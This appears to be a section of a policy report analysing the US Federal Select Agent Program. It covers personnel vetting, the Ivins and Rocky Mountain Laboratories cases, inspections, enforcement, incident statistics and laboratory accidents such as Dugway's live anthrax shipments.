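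Days before the November 12 deadline, HHS amended its rule to allow provisional certificates for entities, and provisional access for individuals, if the FBI had received all their information by that date and they met the other requirements. The Scientist's *US amends select agent regs* reported that a week before the change, the acting director of CDC's program had said that it had made no final decision about researchers whose clearances were late. The amendment let research continue, but it also let some people work with select agents before the FBI had finished checking them.

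The figure of 817 registrations was a forecast, and neither it nor the count of notifications shows how many laboratories destroyed or gave away their agents to avoid registering. In 2015, the first year covered by the program's annual reports, 291 entities were registered, about a third of the forecast. Some of the difference may be due to laboratories that registered and later left, and to changes to the list.

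### Who is registered

At the end of 2024, CDC was the lead agency for 193 of the 230 registered entities and APHIS for the other 37. Fifty of the 230 had agents that both agencies had to oversee. The lead agency handles all communication with the laboratory. HHS and the Agriculture Department introduced this arrangement after laboratories complained that they might have to register twice.

| Type of entity | Number | Share | With BSL-3 laboratories | With BSL-4 laboratories |
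|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 82 | 36% | 69 | 2 |
| State or local government | 66 | 29% | 65 | 0 |
| Commercial | 39 | 17% | 16 | 0 |
| Federal government | 31 | 13% | 20 | 5 |
| Private nonprofit | 12 | 5% | 11 | 1 |

These shares have stayed about the same since 2015. Based on the first notifications, HHS estimated that universities and companies would make up 81 percent of the entities under its rule, but they now make up 53 percent of all registered entities. The botulism company would join a fairly small group of businesses. Fewer than half of them have a BSL-3 laboratory, and none has a registered BSL-4 laboratory.

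### How long approval takes

The program considered 15 applications for new registrations in 2024, and only three of them had arrived that year.

| Year received | Applications | Approved in 2024 | Withdrawn in 2024 | Still under review at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

One applicant waited at least four years for approval, while another got it within a year. A typical wait is hard to estimate from so few cases, and the table omits applications that the program settled before 2024.

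The program did not explain the delays in its annual report. Applicants may have caused some of them, since the program cannot issue a certificate until a laboratory meets every requirement, and a company that applies before it has finished building or hiring could have an application pending for years. The withdrawn applications may have come from institutions that changed their minds. Inspection paperwork is unlikely to have caused waits this long, because the program aims to issue final inspection reports within 30 business days.

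The regulations put little pressure on the government to decide quickly. Commenters asked HHS for time limits on decisions about registrations and FBI checks, but HHS did not add any. It also set no deadline for deciding appeals, although an applicant has only 30 days to file one.

Commenters proposed letting people who were waiting for clearance work under the supervision of someone already approved, at least if the check took more than ten working days. HHS refused because the 2002 Act does not allow access until the check is complete. The botulism company could continue testing with a milligram of toxin in the meantime, but a company that needed the live bacterium would have to wait for clearance.

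The 2002 Act gives HHS 14 days to answer a company's complete application to exempt an experimental product that contains a select agent. Registration involves more work, including a site visit, so 14 days would not be realistic. Congress could still set a longer deadline for registration and pause the clock whenever the program was waiting for the applicant, which would also show who was responsible for a delay.

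## Vetting the people who have access

A certificate of registration allows an institution to hold select agents, but it does not approve anyone to work with them. Every scientist, technician or animal handler with access to the agents must first pass a security risk assessment, which is a records check by the FBI. Under the regulations, a person has access if they could gain possession of an agent, even if they never handle it. Cleaners and repair workers without approval may enter areas where they could gain possession of an agent only under constant escort by an approved person.

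### The security risk assessment

The institution first adds the applicant to its registration in the program's online system, which generates an identifying number for the FBI. The applicant then sends the FBI a questionnaire and fingerprints. The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, a unit of the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services Division, searches electronic records for anything that would make the applicant a restricted person. The FBI reports what it finds, and CDC or APHIS grants or refuses access.

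The FBI checks whether specific facts that Congress listed in the criminal code apply to the applicant. It does not interview the applicant's colleagues and neighbors, as investigators may do for a high-level security clearance. There are nine grounds for refusal, and the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report shows how often each one applied in 2024.

| Restricted persons under federal law | Refusals in 2024 |
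|---|---|
| People who are in the country illegally or unlawfully | 7 |
| People convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful users of a controlled substance | 3 |
| People whom a court or similar body has "adjudicated as a mental defective", or who have been committed to a mental institution | 1 |
| People under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
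| Fugitives from justice | 0 |
| Nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent U.S. residents, and anyone acting for those governments | 0 |
| People with a dishonorable discharge from the U.S. armed forces | 0 |
| Members of terrorist organizations and people acting for them | 0 |

Most of these grounds depend on a record or a legal status, so officials rarely have to judge anyone's character. This makes decisions consistent but crude. The rule on convictions considers the longest sentence the crime could carry, not the sentence the person received, and it applies however old the conviction is. Larry Wayne Harris got only probation for fraud after ordering plague bacteria by mail, but that conviction would now bar him from access to select agents.

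The 2002 Act added some discretionary grounds for refusing or limiting access. The program must turn away a restricted person, but it may choose whether to restrict someone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organization, or of being an agent of a foreign power.

An approval lasts up to three years. The limit was five years until the departments shortened it in 2012. A scientist who collaborates with a second institution can use the same FBI check but still needs approval for access there.

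Anyone refused access has 180 days to appeal in writing and must state the factual basis for the appeal. The agency may consider evidence the applicant never sees if disclosing it could compromise national security or a criminal investigation. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded. This is not very surprising, because an applicant can show that the FBI relied on a mistaken record but cannot argue that an old conviction no longer matters. In 2009 a National Research Council committee recommended that appeals also consider the circumstances behind a disqualifying fact. That would help restricted persons only if Congress changed the law, since the 2002 Act leaves the program no discretion over them.

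### Owners and managers

The FBI also checks private organizations and the people who own or control them. A private university has no shareholders, so its check covers only people who manage its select agents or manage the staff with access to them. If an owner or manager is a restricted person, the government can deny or revoke the organization's registration.

The exemption for government agencies and public universities covers a large part of the program. At the end of 2024, government agencies alone made up 97 of the 230 registered entities, or 42 percent.

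The ownership rule is easy to satisfy. Three investors who each hold a third of a company fall below the 50 percent threshold, and the FBI checks none of them unless they also manage the agents or the staff. The rule would catch a felon who bought a laboratory outright, but it would do much less to reveal who influences a company through a minority stake.

### What 18 refusals can show

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents. The program granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals and approvals of the same person at more than one institution. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons that year, or about one refusal for every 234 approvals. From 2015 to 2023, it identified between 10 and 30 a year.

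| Type of entity | Approvals granted in 2024 | Approvals in force at year's end | Average per registered entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 1,588 | 3,517 | 43 |
| Federal government | 1,250 | 2,763 | 89 |
| Commercial | 650 | 1,221 | 31 |
| State or local government | 431 | 972 | 15 |
| Private nonprofit | 291 | 752 | 63 |

The 9,225 approvals in force outnumber the people approved because some people have access at several places. Federal laboratories have by far the most people with access per institution, and each additional person is another insider who could misuse that access.

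The rule may exclude more people than the low refusal rate suggests. The grounds for refusal are public, so someone with a felony conviction has little reason to apply. Employers often run their own background checks and may reject such a person before the FBI reviews them.

The rate does not show that the 8,902 are trustworthy either. A scientist with a clean record who intends to steal a culture will pass. None of the refusals in 2024 was for a connection to terrorism, perhaps because nobody with such a connection applied, or perhaps because someone did and the FBI had no record of it.

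Measuring deterrence would require knowing how many people abandoned an application or never applied because of the rules, and the published figures do not include this. They do show that the check stops a small and fairly steady number of people each year whom Congress decided to exclude. But 18 refusals, mostly over immigration status and past convictions, provide very little evidence about whether excluding these people prevents any attacks.

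### Bruce Ivins

This limitation became hard to ignore when the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins was a microbiologist and an expert on anthrax vaccines who had worked on anthrax at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. He had authorized access to the bacterium.

Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Justice Department announced the following week that he had acted alone, and it closed the case in February 2010. The case never went to trial, so no jury weighed the government's evidence.

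Much of the case depended on a flask of spores in Ivins's care, labeled RMR-1029. When scientists grew bacteria from the letters, a few colonies looked different because they carried mutations. The FBI developed tests for four of these mutations and applied them to more than 1,000 samples of the same strain that it had collected from laboratories. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced each back to the flask.

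This pointed to a flask that other scientists could also access, so investigators used more conventional evidence to narrow the field. According to the Justice Department, Ivins had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings and could not explain why. The department also accused him of submitting a misleading sample from the flask, which he had denied doing deliberately.

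The National Research Council committee that reviewed the FBI's science in 2011 found the genetic link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The results were consistent with the letter spores having come from RMR-1029, but the committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the committee thought the FBI had not explored this possibility rigorously enough. It did not assess the rest of the evidence or take a position on Ivins's guilt.

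A records check would almost certainly not have stopped Ivins. He had no criminal conviction, and none of the other grounds for restriction applied to him when the letters were mailed. He had received psychiatric treatment, but treatment alone does not make someone a restricted person. Even after the FBI began its checks in 2003, he went on working with anthrax for years while the Bureau was investigating the letters.

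A deeper look at his history might have made a difference. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his medical records with a court's permission and reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness and disturbing behavior that should have disqualified him from a security clearance. It said the Army could have learned this before 2001 by following up on available information. But the panel read the files knowing that the FBI had named him as the culprit, and troubling details look more significant in hindsight.

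For several years, the same investigation focused on the wrong person, Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the Army institute. Officials publicly called him a "person of interest". The government later agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million and cleared him. Vetting based on suspicion would probably have denied Hatfill access while letting Ivins keep his.

### The argument over psychological screening

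After Ivins's death, officials and scientists argued about whether everyone with access to select agents should go through a personnel reliability program. The military uses such programs for people who work with nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department had adopted one for its biological laboratories after the anthrax letters. Supervisors and medical staff assess whether a person is fit for the job, both before and after they start work, and may consider health records, drug tests, finances and behavior.

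Supporters of a wider program argued that locks and guards keep out strangers but don't stop an authorized scientist. Inventories don't help much either, because a thief can take a trace of bacteria from a vial without leaving an obvious shortage, then grow more. If the FBI was right, an insider with a clean criminal record carried out the worst biological attack in the country's history. In the months before the attacks, Ivins had described delusional thoughts in emails to a former colleague, which supporters could cite as the kind of warning an employer should receive and act on.

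Opponents doubted that anyone could identify dangerous scientists. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended against a national reliability program in 2009. It found too little evidence that such programs reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on research institutions. It preferred better management and a culture in which staff take responsibility for one another's conduct.

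Attacks are hard to predict because so few people with access would carry one out. Suppose that one of the 8,902 approved people is planning an attack, and that a psychological test would catch this person nine times out of ten and wrongly flag only one innocent person in twenty. That would be a remarkably good test for something so rare, but it would still flag about 445 innocent people. Someone who failed it would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of being the attacker, and laboratories would have to investigate or remove hundreds of staff to find one.

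Screening might also make things worse. A scientist who is depressed may avoid a doctor if a diagnosis could end their career, and colleagues may hesitate to report a worry for the same reason. Universities also had less experience than the Army with reading employees' medical files, and less reason to expect researchers to accept it.

I think the opponents were right about one-off psychological tests, but their argument is weaker against continued monitoring, because colleagues react to what a person does instead of predicting it from a questionnaire. But the Army's experience is not encouraging. Its institute had a reliability program for part of the time Ivins was under investigation, and he kept his access until late 2007.

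Other safeguards do not depend on judging people. A laboratory could require two people to be present during work with the most dangerous agents, which would have prevented anyone from working long nights alone with anthrax. This rule would require more staff time and would not address material that someone had already removed.

### The suitability rules for Tier 1

President Obama's July 2010 order, which created Tier 1, gave the panel of federal experts four months to recommend practices that would ensure the reliability of people with access to Tier 1 agents, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes customs and trade law. The order also directed agencies to revise or rescind, as appropriate, any of their own security rules that went further than the new regulations, so the new standard could loosen strict programs as well as tighten lax ones.

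The departments adopted a compromise in October 2012, and the Tier 1 provisions took effect the following April. An institution with Tier 1 agents must assess a person's suitability before giving them access, in addition to the FBI's check, and must keep monitoring them afterward. Staff must report incidents or conditions, their own or a colleague's, that could affect someone's ability to work safely or protect the agents from theft. The institution must train staff in how to report and what happens after a report, and its Responsible Official must share relevant information with its safety and security staff.

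Each institution writes its own vetting procedures and decides what makes someone unsuitable. The rules do not require a psychological test or a review of medical records. A university might check references and qualifications and rely on supervisors to notice problems, while a federal laboratory might demand much more. This flexibility avoids forcing military methods on a hospital or a campus, but one institution could accept a person whom another would reject.

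The rules might have helped in a case like Ivins's if a colleague had reported him and a manager had acted, but they would not have guaranteed that anyone opened his medical file. It is also hard to tell how well the rules work, because the program's annual report counts only the people the FBI identified as restricted, not those an institution turned away or removed as unsuitable.

About half of the registered entities hold a Tier 1 agent. The government requires no suitability assessment at the others, where the FBI's records check is the only federal vetting staff undergo for select agent work.

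### The Rocky Mountain Laboratories case

In 2026 federal prosecutors charged two researchers at NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Hamilton, Montana, which has a maximum-containment (BSL-4) facility. Vincent Munster, a Dutch citizen, heads its virus ecology section, and Claude Kwe, a Cameroonian citizen, is a research fellow there.

On January 25, 2026, the two men landed in Detroit on their way home from the Republic of Congo, where they had been working on an mpox outbreak. Customs officers opened a large black case and found 113 small tubes. Both men had told the officers that the case held diagnostic materials, according to FBI agent Robert Holbrook's sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). Munster allegedly denied carrying any biological samples and, when asked what was in the tubes, wrote out a list of test ingredients.

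The FBI had tested 20 of the tubes by late May. Seventeen contained DNA from the mpox virus, and 13 of those were clade I, the type that is a select agent. One had DNA from the chickenpox virus, and two had only human DNA. The samples that the FBI tried to grow did not multiply, so it judged that the virus could not infect anyone.

Prosecutors charged the men with conspiring to import goods contrary to law and making false statements to officers, but not with illegally possessing a select agent. The select agent rules stop applying to an agent once a laboratory has inactivated it by a validated method and confirmed by testing that it is no longer viable. But a certificate signed by the principal investigator must accompany the material, and Holbrook alleged that the men had none. He also cited rules on customs declarations, import documents and the labeling of samples on aircraft.

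These rules were not entirely straightforward. FBI investigators asked the Agriculture Department whether importing isolated mpox DNA needed a permit, and on May 15, almost four months after the seizure, the department answered that it did. But Holbrook wrote that both men had training in the select agent rules and in NIH's import procedures, and that Munster had obtained numerous import permits before. NIH had no record that either man had told its permit office about the samples.

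Scientists and prosecutors disagreed about the danger. The U.S. attorney accused the men of "smuggling viral pathogens on a packed commercial airplane" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*). A dozen scientists told a reporter that any offense seemed to be over paperwork and had posed no threat to the public (Houghton, *Montana scientists, others, fear federal campaign against them*). On the evidence so far, the scientists seem right about the risk of infection, though that would not excuse lying to customs officers, if the men did.

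A grand jury indicted both men on August 20 for conspiracy and false statements, according to tdefender, in *2 NIH Researchers Indicted for Smuggling Mpox DNA Samples into U.S.*, a newsletter from an advocacy outlet hostile to the researchers. The newsletter says the indictment describes a December 2025 meeting at which the men discussed bringing back about 100 samples of mpox DNA for sequencing. Both were free on bond, and Kwe's lawyer stressed that his client is presumed innocent. Each man faces up to five years in prison, and neither is reported to have been convicted.

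One of the nine statutory grounds makes anyone under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison a restricted person, so from August 20 the indictment would bar both men from select agents without any finding of guilt. An airport stop or a criminal complaint has no such automatic effect, so for almost seven months the decision about their access rested mainly with NIH and the program.

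A whistleblower alleged that the men kept their access to the BSL-4 laboratory after the airport stop. If they worked with Ebola virus, a Tier 1 agent, the laboratory was required to keep assessing their suitability and could have suspended them without waiting for a prosecutor.

On May 26, Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana asked HHS's inspector general to examine the laboratory's security, its management of personnel and NIH's procedures for employees under investigation (Office of Senator Tim Sheehy, 2026). The inspector general has since opened a review of employee vetting there, according to *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), but Bureaucracy Times is a small news site and its report still needs confirmation from the inspector general. The review is separate from the criminal case and could find weak vetting at the laboratory even if a jury acquits both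 men.

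## Inspection, incident reports and penalties

The program routinely checks whether registered laboratories follow the rules by inspecting them and requiring them to report accidents and missing material. Insiders can also raise concerns, as the whistleblower at the Rocky Mountain Laboratories did, but this seems to be rare. The inspectors general of HHS and the Agriculture Department run confidential reporting systems for select agents, which received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015.

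### Inspections

Inspectors can come with or without warning. Their fullest inspection is at certificate renewal, when they look at every registered room and document. Between renewals they may return for a compliance inspection. They may also make a verification inspection of the parts of a registration where violations are most likely, often to check whether the laboratory has fixed earlier problems. Maximum-containment laboratories get a separate kind of visit. The program also inspects applicants and some laboratories that want to add a room or make another change.

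The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. CDC did 119 of them, APHIS did 24, and the two agencies did 53 together. The program had 230 registered entities, so at least 34 were not inspected that year.

The number of inspections seems to have fallen in 2025. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports that year, seven of them for visits in 2024, and 12 more were pending in December. This implies about 169 inspections in 2025. A lapse in federal funding limited the program's work from October 1 to November 12, which may explain much of the drop.

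### How inspectors grade violations

After a visit, staff compare the inspectors' notes and the laboratory's documents with the regulations and grade each violation. They consult managers and lawyers when necessary so that they interpret the rules consistently across laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that it issued every final report within its target of 30 business days in 2024. It reports that 88 percent met the target in 2025, and that the funding lapse caused 19 of the 20 delays.

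The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a guide on its website in 2020, describes three grades of violation. A serious violation is an immediate threat to health or security, or a sign that the laboratory needs to change its whole system. Examples include working with a select agent in an unregistered room, giving access to someone the FBI has not cleared, carrying out a restricted experiment without approval, and refusing to let inspectors in.

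A moderate violation could become a threat if nobody corrects it. Examples include a false ceiling that an intruder could get past without special tools, or a failure by staff to follow the procedure for taking off protective clothing. Low-grade violations include inadequate warning signs, missed annual drills and copying errors in the inventory. Inspectors may treat a low-grade violation more severely if the laboratory repeats it.

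These grades depend on danger, and the guide does not mention intent, so a laboratory that forgot to register a room could receive the same grade as one that hid a room.

### From correction to prosecution

A laboratory with only minor problems corrects them and uploads proof to the program's online system. If the violations are serious or numerous enough to suggest a systemic failure, the laboratory has 30 days to resolve them, or it can volunteer for a corrective action plan, which gives it more time in return for regular progress reports. If it neither joins a plan nor fixes the problems within 30 days, it can lose its registration temporarily or permanently.

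| Response | When the program uses it | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased monitoring | Repeated or particular violations suggest that the laboratory is struggling to comply | No published count |
| Corrective action plan | Violations point to a systemic failure | 1 new plan |
| Immediate action | Stopping or changing one activity can remove a serious danger | 10 observations, at 4 entities |
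| Suspension | A violation poses an imminent danger | 0 |
| Revocation | The laboratory is unwilling or unable to comply | 0 |
| Referral for possible fines | Serious noncompliance | 1 |
| Notice to the FBI | A security problem or possible crime | 14 |

No laboratory had its registration suspended in 2024, but inspectors can stop part of a laboratory's work through an immediate action. The program's guide calls this "a limited suspension action" because it can close one room or halt one scientist's experiments. Inspectors might order it if a BSL-3 laboratory has lost its inward airflow or its exhaust filters have failed. The program sent immediate action observations to four laboratories in 2024 and two in 2025.

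The 30-day limit is also flexible in practice. Two laboratories were under corrective action plans in 2024, one of them since 2020.

Under a full suspension, the whole entity must stop working with select agents, although it may keep them in secure storage. The program refers every suspension to another agency for investigation. Revocation is for a laboratory that cannot be trusted even to store the agents. A laboratory in difficulty can also withdraw voluntarily once it has destroyed or transferred its agents, so the lack of revocations does not prove that no laboratory left under pressure. The three entities that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents.

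The program's staff refer cases to HHS's inspector general or to the investigative branch of APHIS, and that office decides whether to seek a penalty. The 2002 Act set the maximum at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, and inflation adjustments have since raised these limits to more than $400,000 and $800,000. The program has made between zero and seven referrals a year since 2015. The only referral in 2024 went to APHIS and concerned a laboratory's inventory and records.

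Criminal cases go to the FBI. Someone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registering it faces up to five years in prison, and a restricted person faces up to ten. Prosecutors have occasionally charged individual scientists, but an institution that breaks the rules usually faces only administrative action and perhaps a fine.

In its annual report, the program concluded that most registered entities comply, "as evidenced by the small number of compliance issues identified in this report." This is weak evidence because the program publishes counts of suspensions, referrals and corrective action plans, but not of the serious, moderate and low-grade violations its inspectors found. Few penalties could mean that laboratories comply, or that the program prefers helping them improve to punishing them. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, since the program offers technical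 help through its corrective action plans.

### Thefts, losses and releases

Anyone who has a select agent, including an unregistered laboratory, must tell the program immediately about a theft, loss or release, even if someone later recovers the material. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for the material. A release means someone was exposed at work or the agent got past primary containment, such as a safety cabinet. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021), the 2002 Act requires the two departments to tell Congress every year how many reports they received and of what kind.

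In 2024 the program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. It notified the FBI of all nine losses. One laboratory later recovered its material. The explanation for the other eight was poor record-keeping, such as a scientist using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. This is plausible, but the evidence for it usually comes from the same laboratory's records and staff. Also, a thief who took only a trace would not cause a reportable loss.

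The other five notices to the FBI concerned a trespasser who did not reach a registered area, a suspected phishing email, a former employee associated with a loss, and two discoveries of select agents that were in the wrong place or missing from the inventory.

The figure of 273 releases says less about registered laboratories than it seems to, because 190 of the reports came from unregistered ones.

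| Releases reported in 2024 | Registered entities | Unregistered entities |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 83 | 190 |
| Reports involving an occupational exposure | 41 | 190 |
| People who received medical checks or treatment | 69 | 876 |

Most of these reports from unregistered laboratories probably began with a patient. A hospital technician may grow bacteria from a blood sample on an open bench, without special protection, and learn only later that the patient had a disease such as tularemia. Everyone who was in the room may then need monitoring or antibiotics. This would explain why unregistered laboratories treated almost five people per report on average, while registered laboratories, which usually know what they are handling, treated fewer than two. According to the program, none of the 2024 releases made anyone ill.

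The 2019 figures look similar, with 13 losses, 219 releases and no thefts, according to program documents that Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, obtained and described in *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*. A chart in the documents lists the causes of 193 releases. In 138 of them, someone had handled an agent outside a safety cabinet or other protective equipment. Failures of protective clothing and similar gear caused 22, needlesticks and similar injuries caused 10, and escaped animals caused 4.

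In a 2012 study in *Applied Biosafety*, CDC staff counted 727 reports from 2004 to 2010, 88 of losses and 639 of releases. Only one loss was confirmed, a shipment that disappeared in transit. Eleven laboratory workers were infected, but none died or infected anyone else.

The average was about 91 releases a year, a third of the 2024 figure. The increase may reflect better reporting by laboratories rather than more accidents. The count may also fall without any improvement in safety, because hospitals have not had to report exposures to the three delisted *Brucella* species since January 2025. *Brucella* often infects laboratory staff who don't know they are handling it.

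### Texas A&M, 2006 to 2008

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University leaned inside to clean a chamber used to expose animals to *Brucella*. She became ill, and doctors diagnosed brucellosis that April. The university knew about the infection but did not report it to CDC. It also did not report blood tests from the same year showing that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

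The Sunshine Project, a small campaign group in Austin, requested documents under the state's public records law and made the *Brucella* case public in April 2007. Neither CDC's inspectors nor the university's own controls had brought it to light. CDC stopped the university's work with *Brucella* that month and suspended all its select agent research at the end of June. When inspectors looked closely, they also found missing vials, unapproved experiments and people working with agents without clearance. The university agreed in February 2008 to pay $1 million.

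The university might have escaped the penalty if nobody had asked for its records. The penalty was heavy enough to make other institutions take reporting seriously, but the case also shows a problem with any system of self-reporting. Reporting an accident draws attention to a laboratory's other violations, and a laboratory that doesn't report one usually faces trouble only if someone else finds out. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, drew lessons from incidents like this one and found that oversight depended partly on laboratories monitoring themselves.

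### Live anthrax from CDC and the Army

Scientists often inactivate a pathogen, killing it while keeping enough of it intact for uses such as testing a detector. The select agent rules no longer apply to the inactivated material, so if some of the pathogen survives, people handle it without any of the required controls and don't know it is alive.

This happened at CDC itself in June 2014. A team in a high-containment laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify bacteria. It treated anthrax bacteria with acid, checked a sample for growth for only 24 hours, and sent the material to laboratories with fewer safeguards. About a week later, a staff member noticed bacteria growing on the plates from that check, which happened to still be in the incubator. More than 80 people may have been exposed, but none fell ill, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. needs to improve oversight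 of labs handling dangerous pathogens*. CDC later judged it very unlikely that anyone had contact with live bacteria.

CDC closed the laboratory involved, whose head later resigned. On July 11 CDC stopped shipments of high-hazard material while it reviewed its procedures, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. It also disclosed that one of its influenza laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample with dangerous H5N1 bird flu and sent it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. The Agriculture Department laboratory had told CDC's scientists in May, but the leaders of CDC, which itself receives other laboratories' reports, did not hear about it for about six weeks.

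Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, shipped live anthrax by mistake to nearly 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years, GAO told Congress. Dugway used radiation to kill the spores, but in May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live ones in a sample that was supposed to be dead, and told CDC. The Defense Department found live spores in more than half of the 33 supposedly inactivated batches that Dugway had in stock.

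Defense Department reviewers concluded that Dugway had tested too little of each batch to detect the few spores that survived irradiation. They also found that scientists had no common standard for how much radiation to use or how to check the result. In September the Army halted work with dangerous agents at its laboratories for a safety review. Army investigators later named 12 people, including a former commander of the site, whose failures may have contributed to the shipments.

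No one fell ill. Dugway was a registered laboratory with regular inspections, but it was a customer who discovered the problem. Late in 2016, the Department of Homeland Security found that a private laboratory had repeatedly sent one of the department's training centers a potentially lethal form of ricin since 2011, according to Security Management's *Containment Strategies* (2018). These cases suggest that inspectors paid too little attention to how laboratories proved that material was safe to exempt from the rules.

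GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reported that the number of incomplete inactivations from 2003 to 2015 was unknown, largely because laboratories did not have to identify them on the program's forms. In January 2017, the departments tightened the rules, requiring laboratories to validate their inactivation methods and keep the signed certificates that later became an issue in the Rocky Mountain case.

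### Fort Detrick, 2019

In June 2019 CDC inspectors found safety problems at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, where Bruce Ivins had worked. Flooding in May 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilized the institute's wastewater, and the institute had switched to chemical treatment. The inspectors found that the new system had mechanical problems and leaks, that staff were not consistently following safety procedures, and that the institute had not kept up their training for high-containment work.

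In July 2019, CDC ordered the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases to stop its select agent research. The order halted work on agents including Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause plague and tularemia. The Army said it had found no dangerous material outside the laboratories. The institute resumed some work in November and returned to full operation in the spring of 2020.

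This case is good evidence that the program can act against a powerful institution before anyone is hurt. But the action left a national biodefense laboratory doing little of its normal research for months. The wastewater problem had also begun a year before the decisive inspection, so the inspectors did not find it especially quickly.

### Regulators that run laboratories

CDC and APHIS operate some of the laboratories that their program regulates. Under an agreement in place since 2012, APHIS leads inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC leads inspections of the Agriculture Department's, which is why APHIS investigated CDC's anthrax exposure. This keeps each agency from leading its own inspections, but each inspects the other knowing that its own scientists will soon be inspected in return. CDC also inspects laboratories at NIH and the Food and Drug Administration, which belong to the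 same department as CDC.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the program did not fully meet all the key elements of effective oversight, including independence. It warned that allowing agencies to oversee their own laboratories could create conflicts of interest. CDC and APHIS had already changed their reporting lines to put more distance between the program and the scientists it regulates, but GAO objected that nobody had comprehensively reviewed which risks remained.

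There is little evidence that the conflict of interest has led to lenient treatment. CDC shut down much of the work at the Fort Detrick institute, but that institute belongs to the Defense Department, so the case does not show how CDC would treat a laboratory in its own department. Fines seem to work differently for federal laboratories. The program refers these laboratories to their own department's inspector general, and the government does not normally fine itself. Texas A&M paid $1 million, but none of CDC, Dugway or the Fort Detrick institute is known to have paid anything. Federal laboratories therefore mainly risk suspension and embarrassment.

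Britain avoids most of this problem by giving the job to its Health and Safety Executive, a workplace safety regulator separate from the laboratories. GAO noted in *High-Containment Laboratories*, its testimony on the 2017 findings, that regulators in Britain and Canada concentrate on biological safety. The American program began as a response to terrorism, so its inspectors have to divide their time between safety and security.

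GAO also found that inspections might not target the riskiest activities, partly because the program had never formally assessed which activities those were. The incidents of the previous few years support this criticism. Dugway's method for killing anthrax went unchallenged for years, yet inspectors can spend hours checking an inventory and find only clerical errors, as the losses reported in 2024 suggest they often would. Inventory checks discourage insiders from taking whole vials, but the program needed a way to decide how much time to spend on them.

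HHS and the Agriculture Department agreed with GAO's 11 recommendations and published a joint strategic plan for the program in November 2018. The program also commissioned a review of risk-based oversight from Sandia National Laboratories, *Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, which compared the program's methods with those used for nuclear materials, aviation and offshore drilling. The strategic plan ended in fiscal year 2021, and CDC's list of the program's publications, *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, included no successor as of July 2026.

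HHS's inspector general was less critical in 2017, finding that CDC had generally met its inspection goals but could strengthen its oversight. Both findings can be true, because an agency can carry out every planned inspection and still look at the wrong things.

In 2016, GAO reviewed eight departments that own laboratories and found that policies were missing or out of date and that senior officials often did not see inspection results. HSToday quoted GAO as saying that without those results, officials struggle to recognize when apparently isolated lapses "point to systemic weaknesses". Six departments generally agreed with all 33 of GAO's recommendations, and the other two said that some required no further action.

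The program has become more open since the anthrax incidents. CDC released an internal review of its select agent division in October 2015, and in April 2016 it started publishing how long inspection reports take. The program released its first annual report that June. Before then, outsiders depended much more on leaks, congressional hearings and records requests.

### No deaths since 2003

The program says that no worker has died from work in regulated laboratories since 2003. It also says that there are no reported cases of illness or death among the general public from this work, and no outbreaks in animals or plants.

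For workers, the claim covers only deaths, so it is consistent with the brucellosis case at Texas A&M and the other infections that CDC counted up to 2010. It also covers only regulated work, which excludes the 2009 Chicago death. The claim about animals is narrower than it sounds, because the program evidently does not count a 2014 incident at Tulane University's primate center in Louisiana as an outbreak. The bacterium that causes melioidosis escaped from a laboratory there and infected several monkeys that were not part of any experiment.

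The program's worker safety record is still impressive. If about 9,000 people had access in each of the 22 years from 2003 to 2024, they worked a total of roughly 200,000 years without a death. That would be unlikely if the true rate were much above 1.5 deaths a year per 100,000 people, less than half the rate of fatal injuries among American workers generally. The comparison somewhat overstates the program's safety, because many people with access rarely handle an agent.

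The same record is much less reassuring about a rare disaster. Suppose the chance of an escape that made members of the public ill were one in ten each year. Most people would consider that intolerable, yet there would still be about a one in ten chance of going 22 years without such an escape. The clean record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is not enough to tell a small risk from a negligible one.

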